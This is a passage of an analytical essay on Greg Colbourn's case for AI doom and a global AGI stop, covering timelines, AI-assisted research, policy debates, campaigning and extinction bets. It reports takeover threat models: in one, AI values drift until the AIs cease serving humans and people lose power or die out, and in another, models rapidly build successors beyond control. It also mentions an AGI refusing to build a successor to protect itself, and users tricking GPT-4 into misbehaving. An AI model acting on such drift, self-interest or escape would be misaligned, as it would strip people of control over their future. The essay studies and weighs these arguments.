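Barnett had also written a version that ends badly, which Colbourn found and posted in the thread that November. In it, AI and robots go from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years, and humans hold power only in name. The AIs serve willingly at first, but competition and cultural change shift their values until they decide to follow other rules. People then lose their remaining influence or die out, perhaps within years or decades of the first AGI. Barnett thought this "somewhat likely" even with near-perfect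 alignment and no deception. He put the probability at or below 50%, mainly because people could ask their AIs to predict the drift and suggest remedies, but he worried that there might be no remedy or that people might fail to coordinate on one.

Barnett's bad ending is in one respect a more serious argument for doom than Colbourn's four steps, because it doesn't depend on speed. A reader who doubts that AIs will produce successors in days and hours still has to explain what would keep AI values steady over decades. But the slower scenario gives people much more time to notice the problem, and Barnett thinks it probably won't happen.

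David Johnston's estimate of a 45% chance of a good outcome relies on a 65% chance that no sudden change breaks people's control methods. Lowering that 65% by ten points lowers the total by about seven. Colbourn argued that control could fail without a sudden change, since users could already trick GPT-4 into misbehaving and people controlled it only because it was weak. Johnston replied that GPT-4 was easier to control than older and weaker chatbots such as Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016. Colbourn then predicted that there would be sudden changes, based on the leaps between GPT generations.

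Another user, TheAntithesis, suggested that an AGI might refuse to build a successor, because it would face the same alignment problem as its makers and a stronger AI with different goals would threaten it too. Colbourn replied that a cautious AGI would also have to stop every less cautious one, which he thought unlikely while companies were racing. His reply is reasonable if several AGIs exist at about the same time. But the suggestion shows that the step from NextAI2 to NextAI3 requires a motive as well as the ability, at least once humans are no longer directing the work.

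### Colbourn's dates

Colbourn has attached dates to the story at least three times.

| When he wrote | What he expected | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Without a moratorium, "we're basically done for in the next 2-5 years" | May 2025 to May 2028 |
| October 2023 | AGI is 0 to 5 years away | October 2023 to October 2028 |
| January 2026 | 10% chance of AGI in 2026 | January to December 2026 |

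None of these had failed outright as of December 2026. The first period has about 17 months left and the second almost two years, and anyone who gives AGI a 10% chance should expect a quiet 2026. The October 2023 claim is also vague. A forum user noted that "0-5 years away" could express anything from 51% to 100% confidence. The weeks-to-hours schedule is easier to judge, and it did not happen. More than two years separated GPT-4 from GPT-5. Frontier training runs have also grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

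The 10% figure comes from *AI Risk timelines* (2026), where Colbourn argues that people should treat the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as the deadline for preventing catastrophe. Most discussions use the year by which the chance reaches 50%. He took the number from a website that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, where people estimate or bet on future events. The site's 80% range for AGI's arrival starts in 2027, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that it arrives earlier. Multiplying that by his own 90% estimate of doom given AGI gives about a 9% chance that AGI arrives in 2026 and leads to doom.

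A commenter objected that the underlying questions don't measure AGI. One Metaculus question on "weak AGI" is about when a single system will be able to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of a US college entrance exam, and finish the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after limited play. Colbourn replied that the rules require one unified system, which would have to be general enough to do much else. The commenter answered that a company could train one neural network on just these tasks without making it good at others. Colbourn agreed, but said nobody seemed to be doing this.

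He agreed that the ability to do AI research as well as top company staff would be more relevant, but warned that by the time it was demonstrated, it might be too late. He also added to the post a step that the commenter had found missing, from AGI through automated AI research to ASI. The objection makes the 10% a much weaker forecast of that ability, but gives no reason to think the true figure is lower, since a test that a narrow system could pass is weak evidence about general systems either way.

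### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The part of the story that has come closest to happening is AI contributing to its own development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test of whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

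Evidence from Google DeepMind on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But at the end of November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The October measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview, though they may have been out of date by November.

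In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's records of how well the company's base models predict unseen text. The models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. AI help with research is a natural explanation, but the trend alone isn't enough to distinguish it from other causes, such as better ideas from human researchers.

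Even a large speed-up might not lead to Colbourn's third step. Ho uses a number, r, to measure the returns to software research. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. AI that does the research can improve itself faster and faster if r is above 1, but the process slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they assume software progress that is too slow, which would put r too low. But they also ignore innovations that help only in very large training runs. Researchers found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains are like this, an AI with brilliant ideas would still need more hardware to benefit from them.

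Phil Trammell raises a different limit in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Having to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results may limit how fast millions of automated researchers can work.

Ho leans towards hardware being a strong limit, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce roughly a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. At the past rate of a 100-fold gain per GPT generation, that would be two and a half generations in a year, whereas Colbourn's scenario has two within days.

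## Does a global halt follow, and what has Colbourn done to bring one about?

Colbourn uses the idea of a "suicide race" to argue from a high probability of doom to a global halt. In *P(doom|AGI) is high* he argues that once the chance of doom reaches 50%, the winner of the race to build AGI can expect to die along with everyone else, so the heads of AI companies have a selfish reason to stop. He suspects that some of them imagine surviving the disaster in a secure compound in New Zealand, and tells them that it won't work.

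The selfish reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that stops alone saves nobody if a rival builds AGI a few months later. A company that thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's may even have a reason to speed up. So the argument supports an agreement among all the companies better than it supports one company stopping alone. Colbourn accepts that the companies may feel trapped, but says somebody senior has to go first by resigning in public and accepting the financial and legal consequences. Three days after Colbourn wrote this, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about AI, but companies kept racing to build AGI.

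### Would a 10% risk be enough?

The commenter who advised Colbourn to argue only for a 10% risk, saying this was enough to justify the same policy, also doubted that company leaders really believed in a 10% risk, even if they said so. The commenter worried that a more extreme claim would make these leaders stop listening. Colbourn replied that arguing for 10% had already failed.

The size of the risk also affects how long a halt is worth having. Suppose, very generously, that a safe AGI would prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that researchers could use a halt to remove the risk completely. At a 10% risk, or 800 million expected deaths, each year of delay would lose 54 million expected lives, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 15 years. At a 90% risk, or 7.2 billion expected deaths, each year would lose only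 6 million, because AGI built now would probably never deliver the benefit. The halt could then last 1,200 years. On these assumptions, a 10% risk justifies a pause of several years but not necessarily the indefinite halt Colbourn wants. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would justify a much longer halt at either risk.

Colbourn has another argument that doesn't depend on a 90% chance of doom. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* he writes that many people in AI and effective altruism would happily play Russian roulette for a shot at utopia, but that it is outrageous to force this on the whole world without a democratic mandate. This objection would still have force if the chance of doom were 10%, and arguably even if it were 1%. But it is an argument for asking the public first, and the public might accept the risk.

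### From star mathematicians to a moratorium

Colbourn's earlier plan was to speed up alignment research. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed paying people such as the mathematician Terence Tao about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year. Leading alignment researchers would pick the recruits, and the pay might go as high as $1 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that famous geniuses tend to come from fields that quickly show whether an answer is right. He thought neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn wanted to test this objection and was willing to spend a significant fraction of his own wealth to do so. He also acknowledged a significant risk that the recruits would make AI more capable instead of safer.

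He wrote the proposal between November 2021 and November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many effective altruist projects, and Colbourn thought it was the wrong moment to talk about spending so much money. He had also asked around privately and found nobody willing to run the scheme. He published the proposal on 30 March 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and a month before he posted the essay on doom. By then he had changed his mind, and he added a note that a global moratorium was now the priority.

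In *AGI rising*, Colbourn called the talent scheme "last year's best plan" and demanded a worldwide halt to training models larger than GPT-4, possibly with a return to GPT-3's level. Strict limits on computing power and data would stay in place until developers could make AI "100% aligned", so that no prompt could get it to misbehave. He wanted more than 100 million people to call for this and the UN Security Council to back it.

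One commenter feared that readers would start "flailing", and thought that civil disobedience or protests outside OpenAI could make mainstream AI researchers hate the people working on alignment. Colbourn replied that alignment researchers could carry on with their work, as climate scientists do, while a separate movement campaigned, since industry self-regulation had already failed.

### The terms of the stop

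By October 2023 Colbourn was calling for a "stop" rather than a pause. Its terms are:

- **Scope:** the whole world, although the stop might begin in one country or with partial regulation.
- **Length:** no end date.
- **Controls:** strict limits on computing power and data, with controls on hardware research if necessary.
- **Restart:** either nearly all experts agree that AI development can go ahead without risking extinction, or a global democratic mandate permits it. Colbourn's ideal is a worldwide referendum.
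- **Pace afterwards:** developers scale up slowly and test as they go.

Colbourn's terms for restarting development are looser than the May demand for perfect alignment. He would accept a plan with a high chance of being safe, and he would let the public restart development even if experts put the risk of extinction at 1% or 10%. He thinks existing models offer at least five years of useful safety research in the meantime.

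Colbourn expects much of the enforcement to come from a taboo. He argues that nobody practises human reproductive cloning, even without a police state to prevent it, because people find it abhorrent. A commenter objected that hardly anyone would benefit from cloning, whereas after 40 years of hardware improvements anyone might get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. Colbourn replied that they would lose control of the AGI before they got rich. But this would deter only people who already share his view of the danger, and it might take only one person who doesn't to train an AGI.

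He also compares AI chips to uranium and large clusters of them to enriched uranium. This comparison works better for the near future, because frontier training runs need huge data centers, which are hard to hide. However, a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as software improved. If software became 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Colbourn assumes, then after five years a permitted training run could achieve what once took about 100 times as much computing power. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the limit by 60% a year or restrict research on algorithms. Colbourn seems willing to accept restrictions on research, since he imagines in a footnote a taboo strong enough to end all progress in algorithms.

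Nuclear treaties have not worked perfectly either. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Colbourn says any gap in AI safety measures would be fatal, and by the same standard a treaty would fail if one country evaded it. In his favour, inspectors would be trying to outwit people rather than a superintelligence, and even a treaty that failed after ten years would have given researchers ten more years.

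### Can someone expect doom and still oppose a stop?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented on the October post that he put the probability of doom at around 80%. He still thought a global stop "basically unworkable" and preferred responsible scaling policies with government enforcement. Under such a policy, a developer must stop scaling unless it meets set safety conditions, for example by showing that it understands its model well enough. If the leading company couldn't do this, its rivals would catch up and have to stop at the same point. Hubinger thought governments were more likely to agree to clear technical criteria than to an unconditional pause. He thought the best way to get such laws was to first press companies to adopt good policies voluntarily.

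Colbourn replied that nobody could scale "responsibly" while subjecting the world to a 10 to 25% risk of extinction. Hubinger was quite confident that developers could scale up at least another hundredfold before the world ended, and wanted the laws in place before two more generations of models. Colbourn pointed out that this was only a couple of years. Hubinger did not trust the world's median voter to judge whether more scaling was safe. Colbourn answered that he meant a consensus on safety among experts, and that he expected the public to be more cautious than the experts.

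The two men nearly agreed on the probability, so their dispute was mostly about what governments would adopt and enforce. A high P(doom) makes a successful stop more valuable without making it more likely. If, for illustration, a stop had a 5% chance of adoption and would remove the risk entirely, while enforced scaling policies had a 30% chance and would halve it, the scaling policies would prevent three times as much expected harm. Someone who thinks scaling policies wouldn't work at all would still prefer the stop.

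The record of voluntary policies has since given Colbourn's side some support. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, includes the charge that the company quietly weakened its own policy, for example by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. A company can always rewrite its own policy. Hubinger's proposal relied on governments to prevent that, so the charge counts against his first step more than his final goal.

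### Would living people prefer the gamble?

Another commenter, who agreed with most of the October post, worried that campaigners were not being honest that a pause might have to last a very long time, potentially millions of years. People alive today would then have to choose between a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetime with a 90% chance of extinction, and almost certainly dying of ordinary causes but leaving a good future to their descendants. The commenter was drawn to the second option but expected many people to prefer the first.

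Colbourn suggested stopping for a few years or a decade instead, and said that ageing was basically solved or would be within a decade or so, a very optimistic claim. A decade-long stop is also hard to reconcile with an indefinite one, especially as Colbourn thinks alignment may be impossible.

At Colbourn's odds, though, the gamble is a poor one for most people. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about their own lifespan would gain from a 10% chance of utopia only if it offered more than 400 years of life. Someone with five years left would need only 50, so the gamble makes more sense for the old and the ill, as the commenter noted. But a halt is better even for them if a cure for ageing is more than 10% likely to arrive in time without AGI.

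Polls suggest the public would not take the gamble. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a survey by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The commenter might reply that people would answer differently if they knew how long the ban could last.

### From a petition to Pause House

Colbourn has found it much harder to get people to act. Colbourn (2023) petitioned the UK government, in *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, to pursue a worldwide halt until alignment research caught up. The petition opened on 28 June 2023 and had 48 signatures by late October. It closed on 28 December with 145, short of the 10,000 that UK Parliament's petition page says are needed for a government response.

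He also used his own organisation and money. In *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work*, Colbourn offered campaigners free accommodation, food and a stipend, although CEEALAR's charitable status required them to stay out of party politics. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Colbourn (2024) sought four to six donors to give about $100,000 each that year. He had already given more than $150,000, mostly to individuals and very new projects, and felt isolated as a donor. A reader later asked under the post whether the circle had gone ahead, but got no reply.

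Colbourn later announced that he had donated $180,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and said such efforts were "pretty much the only way" people would survive the next five to ten years. After readers disagreed, he gave this claim a probability of about 80%, with the other 20% for longer timelines or luck. He also decided to step down as CEEALAR's executive director after nearly seven years to spend more time on stopping AGI.

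In *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn (2025) invited campaigners to live in a 12-bedroom house next door to CEEALAR. Residents get free lodging and vegan food, plus £50 a week if they need it, and agree to spend at least 20 hours a week working towards a pause. Colbourn suggests briefing politicians, making videos or handing out flyers on the seafront. He asks residents who have an income to pay roughly what their stay costs him, £20 a day. At that rate, a resident who receives the stipend costs him £190 a week, or £9.50 an hour for 20 hours' work.

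The wider movement has grown but is still small. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched through London on 28 February, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, in the largest protest about AI so far. According to PauseAI UK, half of the marchers represented Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes. In 2023, Colbourn had urged campaigners to form such alliances, but it is hard to tell how much his advice or money contributed.

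Meanwhile, Colbourn broke with effective altruism. In May 2023 he had hoped to return to the movement's usual work within a year or two, but he later changed his X profile to "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)". He argues that Anthropic now leads the suicide race and that its staff should resign publicly without waiting to get rich from its stock market listing. He blames the movement's attitude on its members' Anthropic shares. This is a claim about motives, like his explanation of low estimates of doom, and it doesn't address Hubinger's argument about what governments would accept.

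### What do the bets show?

Colbourn has made two public bets on human extinction. In bets like these, the optimist pays first because nobody could collect winnings after extinction.

| | Vasco Grilo | Bryan Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the bet | 2024 | 2026 |
| Paid in advance | €10,000, to PauseAI | $250, to Colbourn |
| Colbourn owes | €20,000, adjusted for inflation | $500, adjusted for inflation |
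| Condition | he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 | the world has not ended by 1 January 2030 |

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) puts the annual risk of extinction at about 1 in 10 million and plans to give the winnings, due in January 2028, to animal welfare. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026), an economist who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, says he offered Colbourn the terms Yudkowsky had accepted in 2017. He now expects to double his money in under four years instead of twelve.

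If p is the probability of extinction by the deadline and X is the advance payment, Colbourn's expected gain, ignoring interest, is:

X − (1 − p) × 2X

This is zero when p is 50%. Grilo assumed that investments would grow by 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028 and lower the break-even probability to 40%. Colbourn's 90% applies only if somebody builds AGI, so to reach the 50% needed without investment growth, he would need at least a 56% chance that AGI arrives and has time to do its damage before the deadline.

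His own estimates were close to that. In January 2024 he put the chance of doom by 2030 at about 50%, allowing for a decent chance of a halt. In the discussion of Grilo's bet he called the world "maybe 60% doomed", without giving a date, and elsewhere he put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. He would have preferred a five-year deadline but made an exception to get the first bet agreed.

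Several commenters pointed out that a loan would be cheaper and, like the bet, wouldn't have to be repaid after extinction. Doubling the money in about three and a half years is equivalent to interest of roughly 21% a year on top of inflation, while Colbourn said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, perhaps rising above 15%. He couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. But his main reason for betting was to show that he was serious, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028.

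One commenter objected that a bet made for publicity is less informative about what the bettor believes. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he also thought his investments would more than double. Still, the publicity makes the bets weaker evidence of his probabilities than the sums suggest, and $250 is too little to show much. His offer on X to bet up to $250,000 on similar terms is more impressive, although after nearly a year it had attracted one taker, for about $30.

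Both bets remain open as of December 2026. If Colbourn has to pay Grilo, that will count against his short timelines more than against his 90% estimate. He would also have to pay if governments stopped AGI in time, as PauseAI wants.

### How does the stop compare with pacing?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause and proposed a more limited policy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

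Colbourn's stop and Amodei's plan differ mainly in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Colbourn would keep development frozen until experts agree or the public votes to go ahead, while Amodei would let it continue unless the government finds a reason to block it. Amodei's plan is much closer to what Hubinger wanted in 2023.

The waiting period addresses the step in Colbourn's takeover story where each model builds its successor within days or hours. The wait would help if researchers could find and fix dangerous flaws in two or three months, but Colbourn thinks they need years. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

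Amodei's blocking power could go much further than his waiting period. A government that used it to block every frontier training run would impose something like Colbourn's stop within its own borders, but a global halt would still require other countries to do the same.
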